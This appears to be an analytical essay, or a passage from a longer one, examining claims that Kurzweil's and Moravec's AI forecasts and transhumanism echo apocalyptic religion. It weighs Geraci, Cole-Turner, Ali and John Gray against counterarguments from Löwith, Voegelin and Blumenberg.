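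In 2008 Geraci listed three features that forecasts of machine intelligence share with ancient apocalypses: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly one, and purified bodies for living there. The definition in his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, adds a dualistic view of the world. The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner quotes that definition in *The Singularity and the Rapture* (2012). *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) also discusses the belief that the change is near and inevitable, and the hope of bringing back the dead.

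| Feature | Ancient authors | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Alienation | In 4 Ezra, Ezra complains that people are in torment because they die and know it. | Moravec thinks the worst aspect of death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function". |
| A near and certain change | In 2 Baruch, the ship has almost reached port. | Kurzweil calls the singularity the "inevitable next step" in evolution and dates it to 2045. |
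| A new world | In 1 Enoch, the first heaven passes away and a new one appears. | Moravec expects machines to spread a "subtler world" through space. Kurzweil expects the universe to "wake up". |
| A new body | Paul writes that flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, so believers will change. | Kurzweil thinks that in a virtual world "a virtual body will do just fine". |
| Resurrection | In 2 Baruch, the earth gives back the dead looking as they did when it received them. | Both expect future computers to simulate the dead in enough detail to replicate them. |

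### Five features

The alienation in the ancient apocalypses and in the forecasts of machine intelligence has different causes. 4 Ezra was written under the empire that had burned the Temple, and in it Ezra asks why God lets "Babylon", meaning Rome, prosper while his own people suffer. Ezra also complains, more generally, that it would have been better if the dust had never produced the mind, because the mind knows that it will perish. Moravec and Kurzweil share only this second complaint. In Geraci's summary, they object that people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades in which to think. These limits are real, and a person can object to them without holding any view about the end of history.

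Kurzweil's tone is also very different from Ezra's. When a character in one of Kurzweil's imaginary dialogues accuses him of not liking being human, he answers, much as someone might talk about an old car, that he dislikes only the "limitations, problems, and high level of maintenance" of his "version 1.0 body".

Dualism is a weaker match, because the word covers two different kinds of division. The ancient apocalypses divide the world into good and evil, and history into the present age and the next, while the dualism that Geraci finds in Moravec and Kurzweil is between mind and body. A person can believe in either kind without the other, and the division between mind and body owes at least as much to Plato as to any apocalypse. Paul hoped for a better body rather than life without one, and 2 Baruch expresses the same hope. Kurzweil rejects what he calls an "ornate dualist view" and describes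 himself as a "patternist". He thinks that a person is a pattern in matter, as a standing ripple is a pattern in a stream. Geraci has some basis for calling this dualism, since Kurzweil values the pattern far more than the matter, but the distinction is not between good and evil.

The belief that the change is near and certain fits much better. In 4 Ezra, God has weighed the age and measured out its times, and he will not act until the measure is full. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" extends the acceleration of technology back through biological evolution, and he claims that two world wars failed to make "the slightest dent" in the trend. Hugo de Garis, whom Geraci also discusses, suggests that the laws of physics may lead to supremely intelligent machines. In each case the schedule does not depend on what any particular person does. Geraci nevertheless remarks in *Engineering Prophecies*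 that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true.

Kurzweil guarantees that the technology will arrive but is less sure that it will turn out well, whereas Revelation does not raise the possibility that God might lose. He devotes a chapter to dangers such as engineered viruses and self-copying nanobots, which are robots too small to see. He calculates that the nanobots could double often enough to replace all life on Earth in about three and a half hours, although he thinks they would need longer to spread across the planet.

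Moravec's new world comes in two stages. Robots first give people a life of "comfortable tribalism", which Geraci compares to the Garden of Eden. Machine minds then spread through space and leave biological life behind. Geraci sees the influence of Revelation, where the millennium comes before God makes a new heaven and a new earth. The parallel is specific, but it is weaker evidence of borrowing because Moravec had another obvious reason to include a temporary paradise. Engineers will presumably be able to build robots that do housework before they can build minds that spread through space.

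Paul expects believers' bodies to change "in the twinkling of an eye", while Kurzweil describes something more like decades of repairs. Kurzweil mentions uploading, but the scenario he finds most compelling starts with neural implants that treat disease, continues with nanobots in the bloodstream, and ends when the artificial part of a person's intelligence has outgrown the biological part. "We need a body," he writes, and he expects people to be able to change theirs at will.

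This brings him close to Kevin Warwick, a British engineer whom Geraci lists as a partial exception. Warwick thinks people will add computers to their brains and keep their bodies. David Levy, another exception, doesn't specify whether people will upload their minds or become cyborgs, though he later expressed some sympathy with Moravec and Kurzweil. If Kurzweil also prefers the gradual route, the author Geraci relies on most is partly an exception as well.

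Resurrection is the most striking parallel, and the one where Geraci most overstates Kurzweil's confidence. According to Geraci, both men hold that a replica of a dead person will be as good as the original, because identity lies in the neural pattern. But in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil imagines someone copying him in his sleep and telling him in the morning that nobody needs his old body any more. He concludes that the copy "may look and act just like me, but it's nonetheless not me". He then notes that replacing his brain piece by piece would produce the same thing as the copy, and that his body already replaces its own molecules all the time. He never settles whether the copy would be him. There is less doubt in 2 Baruch, where the dead come back looking the same so that the living can recognize them, and the righteous take on the splendour of angels only afterwards.

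### No God and no judgement

Geraci acknowledged to the news agency AP (2025) that the forecasters "slide out God" and substitute a scientific law of their choice. An exponential curve can supply a schedule, but it can't replace the God of the apocalypses, who also notices who has suffered, keeps his promises to them and punishes those responsible.

The punishment mattered a great deal to the ancient authors. In 1 Enoch, the kings and the mighty beg for mercy and do not get it. In Revelation, God has everyone whose name is missing from the book of life thrown into a lake of fire. A first-century Jew under Roman rule would have found an apocalypse badly incomplete without a judgement.

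Moravec and Kurzweil have nothing comparable. Moravec expects no wicked machines because "antisocial software would sell poorly" and manufacturers would soon stop making it. Kurzweil expects most of his generation to miss the chance to live forever, but only because they don't know that they could already be slowing their ageing, not because they have done anything wrong.

Ezra and Kurzweil also differ in how they claim to know the future. Ezra learns about it from the angel Uriel. Kurzweil (2005), in *So what is the singularity?*, a set of questions and answers about his forecast, points readers to more than forty graphs. The graphs may not support his conclusions, but readers can check the data behind them, which they cannot do with Uriel's revelations.

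The resemblance is real but uneven, and Geraci's method makes it look stronger than it is. He chose books that were already full of immortality and cosmic awakening, then compared them on the features that looked most apocalyptic. Some of these features are also very common. Weight-loss advertisements, for example, appeal to dissatisfaction with the present body and promise a new one soon, with guaranteed results. Moravec and Kurzweil also predict the resurrection of the dead and the transformation of the universe, and these predictions are Geraci's best evidence. To find out how unusual the whole combination is, he would need to score other forecasts in the same way, such as 1950s books about atomic power or space colonies.

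### Roboticists and Second Life

Comparing texts can't show how many people believe them, so for his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online world where people meet and talk through virtual bodies.

Geraci also visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked for years. If belief in mind uploading motivated roboticists anywhere, it should have done so there. But many of the people he met told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims, although many of the older faculty knew Moravec and quite a few graduate students had come across the ideas in science fiction. Geraci finds it odd that the apocalyptic imagination keeps such a low profile while "permeating many robotics communities", but a simpler explanation is that it hadn't spread very far in this one.

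Geraci also surveyed robotics hobbyists, whom he recruited through the website robots.net and elsewhere. Thirty per cent had read at least one of the books he classes as Apocalyptic AI. This is weak evidence of belief, since people who build robots for fun would probably read some famous books about robots anyway. He thinks that faith in the singularity is more common among AI researchers, but his evidence is mainly philosophers' conference sessions and a remark by Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who dislikes the idea.

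In Second Life, he found that mind uploading had a strong following among transhumanists, and that many other users shared their general outlook. This shows that the hope appeals to people with no professional interest in it. But Second Life users already choose to spend time in a virtual body, so they are probably more attracted than most people to the idea of living in one permanently.

Geraci concluded from his fieldwork that Western robotics research, for the most part, "does not and cannot depend upon" the promises of Apocalyptic AI, a conclusion Noble would have disliked. For example, someone who builds a firefighting robot wants to put out fires.

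### Congress and Singularity University

Geraci instead sees the influence of these beliefs in public opinion and funding. He argues that popular science books shape what citizens, companies and governments expect from robots, and that religious themes give the books cultural authority. If the public expects machines to deliver immortality rather than better household appliances, it will spend its money differently.

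Some of Geraci's evidence shows only that people had heard of the singularity. In June 2008 *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the main professional body for electrical engineers, published a special report on it. Most of the contributors thought the singularity was very distant or impossible, but Geraci counts the report as proof of the idea's growing importance because the editors considered it worth debating.

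Geraci's boldest claim is that advocacy by Kurzweil and others led Congress to double its spending on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter on the scale of molecules. Congress invited Kurzweil to testify in favour of the funding in 2003, and he described humans as the species that "inherently seeks to extend our own horizons". But the federal nanotechnology programme was already running by then, and it had other supporters who talked about industry and foreign competition. Congress mentioned hyperintelligent machines in the resulting law, but as a concern. None of this shows that legislators voted for the money because they hoped to live forever.

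William Sims Bainbridge is a better example because he was a believer with an official position. He was a programme director at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American research, and he co-edited the proceedings of government-sponsored conferences on using technology to enhance human abilities. He was also a founding member of the Order of Cosmic Engineers, a group that wanted to make mind uploading possible. Geraci does not identify a grant that someone without Bainbridge's beliefs would have refused, so it is hard to tell how much difference those beliefs made.

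Kurzweil's Singularity University opened on a NASA site in California with funding from Google and several entrepreneurs, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. Geraci regards the university as the most dramatic proof of the movement's power. Its founders used Kurzweil's books as textbooks, but they also taught finance, energy and law, and promised to teach executives how new technologies might change their companies within five to ten years. Executives could find that useful without being interested in predictions about the future of the galaxy.

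### Robots with the Buddha-nature

Thomas had cited Japan, an inventive country without a Christian past, as evidence against Noble. Geraci uses Japan to support his own thesis. If religion affects how people imagine robots, people in a country with different religions should imagine them differently, and he thinks the Japanese do.

In Shinto, the indigenous Japanese tradition, a sacred power called kami can be present in trees, rocks and rivers, and in objects people make. In the early days of industrial robotics, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when a factory installed new robots, and workers brought the machines flowers. In 1928 the public saw a golden automaton built by Makoto Nishimura to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession. It looked so much like a Buddhist statue that some people prayed to it. Minoru Asada, a robotics professor at Osaka University, believes animism leads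 Japanese people to see a robot as "a friend or partner".

The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential to become a buddha. Geraci points out that this is less dramatic than it sounds, because in Mori's form of Buddhism everything has the Buddha-nature, and Mori does not claim to know that a robot will ever be conscious. In Mori's account, robots have a part in salvation, but people do not have to leave their bodies and move into robots to be saved.

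The Japanese case shows that people can build advanced robots without expecting an apocalypse, so the technology alone doesn't produce the belief. The case is weaker evidence that religion explains the difference between Japan and America. Postwar Japan also had a popular comic-book robot hero and manufacturers who were eager to automate, and either might make people friendly towards robots. Geraci also compares different kinds of sources, using futurists' books for America but factory ceremonies and engineers' remarks for Japan. A fairer test would count how many Japanese books that predict superhuman machines also promise eternal life. Geraci says that the subject needs considerably more data.

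He has since published a book comparing India with the United States. In an extract, *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, he firmly restates the claim that the salvation science and technology promise has its roots in Christian theology. He was more careful in his 2010 article, where he admitted that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload minds by studying ancient Christianity, although he thought the connection was clear in hindsight. But in hindsight the same wish can be connected to many other things, such as the first Chinese emperor's search for an elixir of immortality two centuries before Paul was born.

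### Hal Lindsey's timetable

An American writing in 2005 was much more likely to have read about the end of the world in a paperback than in 4 Ezra. Cole-Turner, who teaches at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, therefore compares Kurzweil with the popular evangelical authors Hal Lindsey, Rick Warren and Rob Bell. He estimates they may have sold more than 100 million books between them.

The closest match is Lindsey's prophecy in *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), written with Carole Carlson. Lindsey and Kurzweil both expect the great change within a generation, divide it into stages and think people can know the stages in advance. Lindsey counted about forty years from the founding of Israel in 1948. He expected the Rapture, the tribulation and the millennium, after which Christ would take apart the atoms of the galaxy and reassemble them as a new heaven and earth. Kurzweil expects technological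 progress to accelerate into the singularity, after which intelligence will saturate nearby matter and then spread to the rest of the universe and possibly to other universes.

Lindsey is even more cheerful than Kurzweil about the new body. He says it will not age or feel pain, and he suggests that readers with a weight problem will especially enjoy eternity.

Cole-Turner finds that the main difference between Lindsey's and Kurzweil's accounts is who drives events. In Lindsey's, humans are almost spectators, and they use technology mostly to destroy one another. In Kurzweil's, humans build the machines that bring on the singularity, although they lose control of events soon afterwards. God is present from the beginning of Lindsey's account, while something like God arrives at the end of Kurzweil's.

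Warren and Bell fit much less well. Warren calls it futile to speculate about the date of Christ's return, and Bell thinks that heaven is this world, renewed by God with people's help. Warren and the philosopher Nick Bostrom use similar words for different ideas. Bostrom has written that transhumanists see human nature as a work in progress. Warren tells his readers, "You are a work in progress," but he means that God is improving their characters, and he calls the wish to become a god Satan's oldest temptation.

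Cole-Turner doesn't decide why Kurzweil and Lindsey are alike. He suggests that centuries of Christianity may have produced a culture of "perpetual discontent and expectation", in which case Kurzweil's forecasts would descend from Christianity, but only in a vague sense. The two men might also have been writing for the same market, since a change expected within the reader's lifetime sells more books than one centuries away.

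Syed Mustafa Ali, who approaches the subject through critical race theory, objects that Geraci studies religion separately from race. In Ali's view, the two have been entangled since Europeans began to build colonial empires. He connects Apocalyptic AI, especially the fear that machines could end humanity, with what he calls "White Crisis", and he regards such talk as a strategy, perhaps only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance when others challenge it.

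Part of this objection is persuasive. Geraci's table of features leaves out who was writing and for whom. 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch came from a conquered people who looked forward to the fall of an empire. Moravec and Kurzweil were successful men in the most powerful country in the world, and their forecasts do not require anyone powerful to fall. But Ali's stronger claim is hard to test. Kurzweil complains about slow neurons, heart disease and death, which affect everyone, and it isn't clear what he would have written differently if he had no interest in white dominance.

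### Kurzweil on God

Kurzweil has responded to the charge that his views are religious. The writer George Gilder described them as a substitute vision for people who had lost their faith in the traditional object of religious belief. Kurzweil calls this understandable and concedes "at least apparent similarities" between expecting the singularity and expecting what religions promise. But he denies that he was looking for an alternative to religion. He began studying technological trends because, as an inventor, he needed to know when the parts for his inventions would be ready. His theory grew out of that work, and the questions about mortality and the purpose of life came later. He writes that being a "Singularitarian" is a matter of understanding, not faith.

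This is a good answer to one version of the motive claim, because an inventor who launches a product before the chips are fast enough loses money and so has a strong reason to predict trends accurately. Kurzweil also mentions being active as a teenager in a Unitarian youth organization. Unitarians are among the least apocalyptic religious groups, so he probably did not learn to expect the end of the world there.

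But the answer explains only why he started drawing graphs, not why he thinks they lead to eternal life. His motive for that belief may have been neither commercial nor religious. He was a young man when his father died, and he has said that he hopes to re-create him from the papers he left behind, which a son could want without knowing Paul's teaching on resurrection.

Kurzweil also weakens his case a few pages later, where he prints a dialogue with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Gates calls Kurzweil's optimism almost a religious faith, and Kurzweil replies, "Yes, well, we need a new religion." He would keep the old religions' respect for consciousness and add the importance that the arts and sciences give to knowledge. Gates wants a charismatic leader, but Kurzweil thinks this belongs to the old model and proposes a charismatic operating system. Asked whether the new religion has a God,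 he says, "Not yet, but there will be," once intelligence has filled the universe and woken it up.

Some of the religious language in these forecasts is a joke, but Kurzweil's theology is serious. He argues that monotheists describe God as having infinite knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love. Evolution produces more of each without ever reaching infinity, so he concludes that it moves towards God and that freeing human thought from its biological limits is "an essentially spiritual undertaking". In an online Q&A, he denies that he is trying to play God and says he is "trying to play human".

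The argument is odd because it makes God a direction rather than the person Paul prayed to. Kurzweil also opens the chapter with an epigraph by the futurist John Smart that reverses the descent claim. Smart suggests that people may have come up with apocalyptic ideas because they had dimly noticed that change was accelerating. That seems unlikely, since a farmer in first-century Judea used much the same tools as his grandfather.

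Lanier was less polite than Gilder, calling the singularity "a new religion – and a particularly kooky one at that" in *When Humans & Machines Merge*, David Kushner's profile of Kurzweil for *Rolling Stone*. Geraci is friendlier and credits Kurzweil with intellectual honesty about his spiritual claims, but he classes transhumanist groups as religious even when their members call themselves philosophical or scientific. He uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as negotiating what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. That definition is broad enough that a seminar comparing people with chess computers and chimpanzees would arguably count as religious, so a transhumanist can accept Geraci's label without conceding much.

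By 2025 Kurzweil seemed to have stopped resisting the comparison to religion. When an AP reporter asked whether he considered AI his religion, he eventually said yes. He explained that his thoughts about the future affected his sense of what he was doing in the world.

### The same language with money behind it

In the same article, Geraci said that the way people talk about AI had changed little since he began studying it in the early 2000s but had spread surprisingly far. "What was once very weird is kind of everywhere," he said. Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) likewise traces the dream of escaping the body from Moravec and Kurzweil to their "more contemporary emissaries".

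Some of the forecasts have changed, though the language may be the same. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, described what might happen "if everything goes right with AI". In the passages that AP quotes, he imagines that within five to ten years people could defeat most diseases, lift billions out of poverty and see a renaissance of liberal democracy. As in the ancient apocalypses, a much better world is near. But Amodei makes it conditional, people have healthier bodies rather than new ones, and the dead are not resurrected. Liberal democracy is also not part of the future that Revelation describes. Amodei's forecast therefore matches fewer of Geraci's features than Kurzweil's does.

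Geraci offers two explanations for the spread of such talk, and the first is money. He says the fantasy did not earn anyone much twenty years ago, but now "there's a financial incentive to Sam Altman saying AGI is right around the corner". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loose name for AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. This explanation does not depend on any influence from apocalyptic religion.

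The second is that human beings are "deeply, profoundly, inherently religious". Geraci thinks that many people in Silicon Valley have given up ordinary religion and that AI now meets the need religion used to meet. This is a claim about motive, and unlike much of his argument, it could be tested fairly easily. If he is right, unbelievers at an AI company should be more enthusiastic about the singularity than churchgoing colleagues with the same jobs and shareholdings.

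## What does John Gray mean by calling transhumanism a secularized faith?

John Gray makes a more sweeping claim than Geraci's about Silicon Valley. Gray, who taught European thought at the London School of Economics, thinks nearly everyone in the modern West who gave up religion replaced it with belief in progress. In his view, a transhumanist has much the same faith as a liberal who expects her grandchildren to live in a kinder world, but takes it further.

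Gray thinks the old religions were illusions too, and he does not want people to return to them. But he thinks they reflected a better understanding of human beings than their secular successors do.

### The argument

Gray never sets out his argument in one place, so the rough summary that follows draws on *Straw Dogs* (2002), *Black Mass* (2007), *The Immortalization Commission* (2011) and *The Soul of the Marionette* (2015).

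1. Christians taught that history is a single story that ends in salvation. The Greeks and Romans saw no such story.
2. Modern Europeans who stopped believing in God kept the story and expected human knowledge to do the saving.
3. Scientific knowledge accumulates, but each generation has to learn ethics and politics afresh and can lose what earlier ones gained.
4. The belief that growing knowledge will save humanity therefore goes against the evidence, and people hold it because it consoles them.
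5. Transhumanists hold an extreme form of this belief. They expect knowledge to free the mind from the body, as the ancient Gnostics did.
6. Transhumanism is therefore a religious faith in secular form. It will disappoint its followers, because the people who control the new technology will be as quarrelsome as people have always been.

*Black Mass* is mainly about the first two steps. Gray opens it by calling modern politics "a chapter in the history of religion", according to an excerpt from Macmillan. *Straw Dogs* is mostly about the next two, and First Things' *Superstitious liberalism* quotes him as saying there that progress outside science "is simply a myth". He discussed transhumanism itself mainly in the two later books.

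### Can moral gains last?

Gray defends the first four steps most compactly in his essay *An illusion with a future* (2004). Aristotle thought that societies grow and decline as plants do, and Hume expected peace and freedom to alternate with war and tyranny. Hindus and Buddhists hoped to be free of time. But Christians saw history as a moral drama that begins with a rebellion against God and ends with the Last Judgment. Gray relies here on Norman Cohn's *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), a study of medieval sects that expected a flawless new world to replace the old one. He thinks Marx and the anarchist Bakunin expected the same thing without God's help.

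But in the same essay Gray traces the idea of progress to both Christian hope and the growth of science, and he dates it to about two centuries ago. Christians had already been hoping for salvation for some eighteen hundred years, but belief in progress appeared at about the time science began to change how people lived, which suggests that science played the larger part. Gray himself regards scientific advance as real and, short of an enormous catastrophe, unstoppable. People who had seen vaccination and the railway had reason to expect further improvement, regardless of religious teaching.

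The third step is partly right. A physics student can start from Newton's laws without rediscovering them, but people in a country that has been at peace for decades may forget how to keep it. The Kirkus review of *Black Mass* highlights Gray's remark that people know more without becoming more civilized. Gray cites the wars and massacres of the twentieth century as evidence.

This shows that people can lose moral gains. Gray's fourth step depends on the stronger claim that they always lose them. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888 and has not brought it back. Gray could correctly answer that Hitler and Stalin revived slavery in their labour camps, but those camps later closed.

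In Times Higher Education's *Liberal portions of blame*, the interviewer, a self-described liberal humanist, told Gray that he did not recognize himself or other humanists in *Straw Dogs*. Few of them believe that human life can become perfect, and few deny that progress can be reversed. Gray himself concedes in his essay that nobody now thinks progress is inevitable, and that most secular humanists hope only to inch forward. A person can campaign against torture without any faith in salvation, knowing that a later government might bring torture back.

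Transhumanists can answer Gray in a way that ordinary liberals cannot, because his third step depends on human nature staying as it is, and they propose to change it. Gray's favourite early example is J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer and lifelong communist who speculated about the far future in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929). *A Vision of the Future* (Callahan, 2015), a blog post, quotes Gray on Bernal, and a reader pointed out in a comment that the two men partly agree. Bernal also doubted that human beings as they are could keep progress going, and he concluded that they would have to alter themselves.

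Gray answers that the same flawed people will do the altering. Flavorwire's *Will Our Robot Overlords Be Freer Than Us?* quotes him as writing that thinking machines will be the work of "flawed, intermittently lucid animals". The machines could still be better than their makers, since people who are bad at arithmetic have built excellent calculators. But arithmetic has right answers that everyone accepts. If engineers could choose how loyal or aggressive the next generation should be, they would first have to agree on an answer, and Gray has good reason to doubt that they would.

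### The God-builders and Lenin's body

Gray's main historical case comes from Russia. Nikolai Fedorov, an Orthodox thinker who wanted science to raise the dead, openly drew the idea from his religion. The Oxford Martin School quotes him describing the day of resurrection as "divine, awesome, but not miraculous", because people would bring it about through knowledge and common labour. His ideas influenced the cosmists, who saw space travel as a path to immortality. In *Dear Google, please solve death*, Gray (2017) quotes the slogan "Dead of the world, unite!" from a manifesto they published in Petrograd in 1920.

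Fedorov also influenced some of the Bolsheviks known as God-builders. They included the writer Maxim Gorky, the education minister Anatoly Lunacharsky and the trade minister Leonid Krasin. Gray writes in *Are Sergey Brin And Mark Zuckerberg God-Builders?* that they believed science would give humans godlike powers and deliver at least the most valuable specimens from death. This description is rather narrow for Lunacharsky, who in his books on religion and socialism mainly wanted workers to revere humanity itself and wrote less about laboratory science.

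When Lenin died in January 1924, Krasin and Lunacharsky were leading figures on the funeral committee, which Gray calls the Immortalization Commission. Krasin tried to freeze the corpse with a refrigerator imported from Germany because, in Gray's account, he hoped scientists would one day bring Lenin back to life. The freezing failed, and condensation made the corpse decay faster, so embalmers preserved it with chemicals instead. It still lies in the mausoleum on Red Square.

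Gray is probably right about Krasin, who had predicted in a funeral speech three years earlier that science could one day resurrect great historical figures. It is much less clear that the Soviet state kept Lenin's body because of this hope. Someone who wanted to keep a corpse fit for public view might also have tried refrigeration. The commission's full name referred to immortalizing Lenin's memory, which is an ordinary Russian expression for commemorating someone.

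There was also a political reason to keep Lenin's body. According to *Lenin's Embalmers*, in the London Review of Books, Stalin pushed for embalming on the ground that comrades in the provinces could not bear to see a Russian cremated. His rival Kamenev objected that this resembled the "priest-mongering" Lenin had denounced. If Stalin wanted a relic for people to visit, his model was the Orthodox saints, whose bodies believers had venerated for centuries without relying on technology. *Necro Leninism*, by thestalinera, reports that the Bolshevik official Avel Enukidze denied that anyone wanted a relic. The newsletter still agrees with Gray about the influence of cosmism and God-building.

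The God-builders tried to immortalize Lenin, although he thought their ideas were nonsense. Gray admits that Lenin always kept his distance from them because their ideas owed so much to religion.

Even if Gray is right about everything that happened in Moscow, he still has to show that it influenced transhumanists in California. He told The Daily Beast, in *Human Quest for Immortality* (2011), that Kurzweil's ideas were "essentially a resurfacing" of the earlier dream, but people can arrive at a dream of immortality independently. New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* reports that many transhumanists regard Fedorov as their founding saint, but they may have adopted him after forming their beliefs. Gray has therefore documented a line of descent from Orthodox Christianity to Krasin, but only a resemblance between Krasin and Kurzweil.

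The other half of *The Immortalization Commission* supports Gray better, at least on motive. It follows a group of upper-class English people, including the former prime minister Arthur Balfour, who looked for scientific proof that the mind survives death. Tenner explains in *Do You Want to Live Forever?* that most of them had lost their religion, and that Darwin's theory had left them afraid that humans were merely animals. They collected texts that they believed the dead were dictating. Some of them arranged the birth of a boy who they believed the spirits had planned as a messiah.

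In *The Immortalization Commission by John Gray*, White writes that the philosopher Henry Sidgwick took part in the research because he feared that morality would have no foundation without God. Sidgwick and his friends turned to science for what religion had stopped giving them. The motive Gray attributes to transhumanists therefore exists, but the example of a few Edwardian spiritualists doesn't show how common it is among people who work on computers.

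Tenner thought Gray was using this history to expose modern hopes of immortality through their "tainted lineage", and expected some readers to feel their suspicions were confirmed. White could not see how a catalogue of Soviet crimes bore on whether people could survive death or should want to. Gray does connect the two, arguing that the wish to remake humanity encouraged the Bolsheviks to treat living people as raw material. But the Bolsheviks also wanted grain and obedience, which would have given them reasons to use terror even if none of them had heard of Fedorov.

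### A manual for living forever

Gray challenged Kurzweil directly in an essay for The New York Review of Books about *Transcend* (2009), a self-help manual Kurzweil wrote with the physician Terry Grossman. The book includes menus, an exercise programme, supplement doses and a schedule of blood tests. Readers who follow it are supposed to live long enough for new technology to let them live forever.

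Gray begins with precedents for Kurzweil's ideas. Bernal imagined people as brains in cylinders, wired together to exchange thoughts without speaking, and thought they might eventually dissolve into light. The French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin expected matter to become ever more conscious until the universe was a single self-aware being, a culmination he called the Omega Point. Gray sees nothing in Kurzweil's work to suggest that Kurzweil knew of Teilhard or the mystical traditions that his ideas resemble. He concedes that the affinities by themselves "do not invalidate Kurzweil's arguments". He is also agnostic about the technology and allows that molecular robots may arrive, perhaps in the near future.

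Gray disputes the meaning that Kurzweil finds in all this. Kurzweil presents technology as the next step in evolution, which increases order, and he equates increasing order with progress. Gray replies that Darwin's great advance was to explain living things without assuming any purpose in nature. Natural selection has no goal, so nobody can be closer to reaching it than anyone else. Biology also cannot establish that more order is better, or that people should devote their lives to producing it.

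Gray is right that Darwinian evolution has no goal. This weakens Kurzweil's claim that the universe has a purpose. It also weakens his habit of drawing one trend line through both biology and engineering, because natural selection doesn't guarantee that the trend will continue. It is a weaker objection to a forecast about computers alone, because chip designers do have goals, and whether they will meet them depends on chip technology.

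Gray next asks why anyone should want this future. Kurzweil answers that humans are the species that reaches beyond its limits, so people who transcend biology will still be human in the way that matters. Gray objects that this gives no direction. Nietzsche, whom Kurzweil quotes, considered compassion one of the limits that higher human beings should leave behind, and Gray thinks Kurzweil has no grounds for disagreeing. Gray argues that any plausible account of a good human life would include the limitations to which compassion responds.

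Kurzweil could say that he values compassion. Few people value it because of how they define the human species. Gray's argument also seems to prove too much, since nobody thinks worse of a doctor for curing a child of leukaemia, even though the cure removes an occasion for compassion.

Gray is more persuasive about merged minds. He recalls George Eliot's story "The Lifted Veil", in which a man who can read other people's thoughts is so repelled by them that his marriage collapses. He also points out that love and courage require separate people, so they would disappear if everyone dissolved into one cosmic consciousness. This is a serious objection to such a future, but Kurzweil isn't obviously committed to that future. He also expects people to design virtual bodies for themselves, which suggests that they will remain distinct.

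The objection to mind uploading is that "the file is not the person". Gray argues that a scan can preserve only what a computer can represent as information and would lose the rest of the person. The result would be a shadow with less self-awareness than the ghosts in the Greek underworld.

Gray assumes that some part of a person, the "rest", could never be turned into information, and a believer in uploading denies this. *The Disappearing Human* (2017), an article in the journal *Religions*, suggests looking for it in neuropeptides, chemicals that affect mood and act throughout the body. Immune cells both respond to them and make them. A scan of the brain's wiring would therefore omit a good deal of what shapes a person's feelings. This makes uploading harder than its advocates tend to suggest, but a computer model can include chemistry too. More biology may not settle the deeper questions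 of whether a perfect copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person.

Gray's most practical objection is that stored minds would depend on disks, power stations and a society peaceful enough to maintain them. He raised a similar problem in the 1980s with some Californians who planned to have their bodies frozen until medicine could revive them, which they expected to take about a century. He asked whether the companies storing them would survive another hundred years like the last, with its wars and its stock-market crash. They looked at him blankly, although several frozen bodies had already thawed at Chatsworth, near Los Angeles, after the organization storing them ran out of money.

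Gray could have made all of these objections without mentioning religion. He uses the secularization thesis to explain why intelligent people overlook such obvious difficulties, and that explanation depends on the history being right.

### Did progress inherit anything from Christianity?

Others had argued over that history long before Gray. The American historian Carl Becker cast doubt on the Enlightenment's utopias in *The Heavenly City of the Eighteenth-Century Philosophers* (1932), which the *London Review of Books* piece on *Black Mass* mentions as a predecessor. The main dispute took place among German-speaking philosophers after the Second World War.

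Karl Löwith's *Meaning in History* (1949) traces the idea that history as a whole has a meaning from the nineteenth century back to the Bible. Löwith argued that the Greeks expected history to repeat itself, while Jews and Christians looked forward to its fulfilment. Marx kept the Christian pattern, with the working class as the chosen people and communism as the kingdom of God. Löwith did not think this did Christianity much credit, because he read the New Testament as promising that Christ would save people from the world, not that the world would improve. In his view, belief in progress came from Christianity, but early Christians would have rejected it.

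In *The New Science of Politics* (1952), the political philosopher Eric Voegelin blamed this inheritance on Joachim of Fiore, who had divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Spirit and so placed perfection inside history. Voegelin called the movements that followed Gnostic, because their leaders claimed to know where history was going and how to bring about its perfect end. He applied the label to Puritans, positivists, communists and Nazis. VoegelinView's *Voegelin Among the Machines* extends it to transhumanists and compares their hopes with the "unshakeable race" of transformed humans in one ancient Gnostic school. Late in life, Voegelin accepted that Gnosticism was only one strand among several, along with apocalyptic belief and magic.

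Hans Blumenberg attacked the whole approach in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). "Secularization" had once meant the state's seizure of Church property, and he thought philosophers' use of the word still carried an accusation of theft. Anyone who makes that accusation ought to show that the modern idea is the same as the Christian one, and Blumenberg argued that it isn't. In Christian eschatology, God breaks into history from outside and ends it, whereas someone who believes in progress expects a process already under way within history to continue.

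He also argued that the idea of progress had modest origins of its own, among people who were not trying to explain the purpose of history. Astronomers needed observations that took many lifetimes to collect, so they came to see knowledge as the work of generations. In the seventeenth century, critics began to argue that modern writers could equal the ancients.

Blumenberg argued that progress so often sounds like salvation because Christianity had taught people to ask about the meaning of all history. When they lost confidence in the Christian answer, they kept asking and stretched the idea of progress to provide a new one. He called this "reoccupation". In his view, this got modern people into trouble because the idea of progress was never meant to answer that question.

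*The Fallacy of Human Freedom*, in The National Interest, quotes Gray's remark that the Christian story needed "many transmutations" before it became the myth of progress. Blumenberg would ask what remained of the Christian story after those changes. Löwith replied to Blumenberg that he had claimed only that biblical faith made the modern idea of progress possible. That is easier to defend but much weaker than saying that people who believe in progress are practising a religion.

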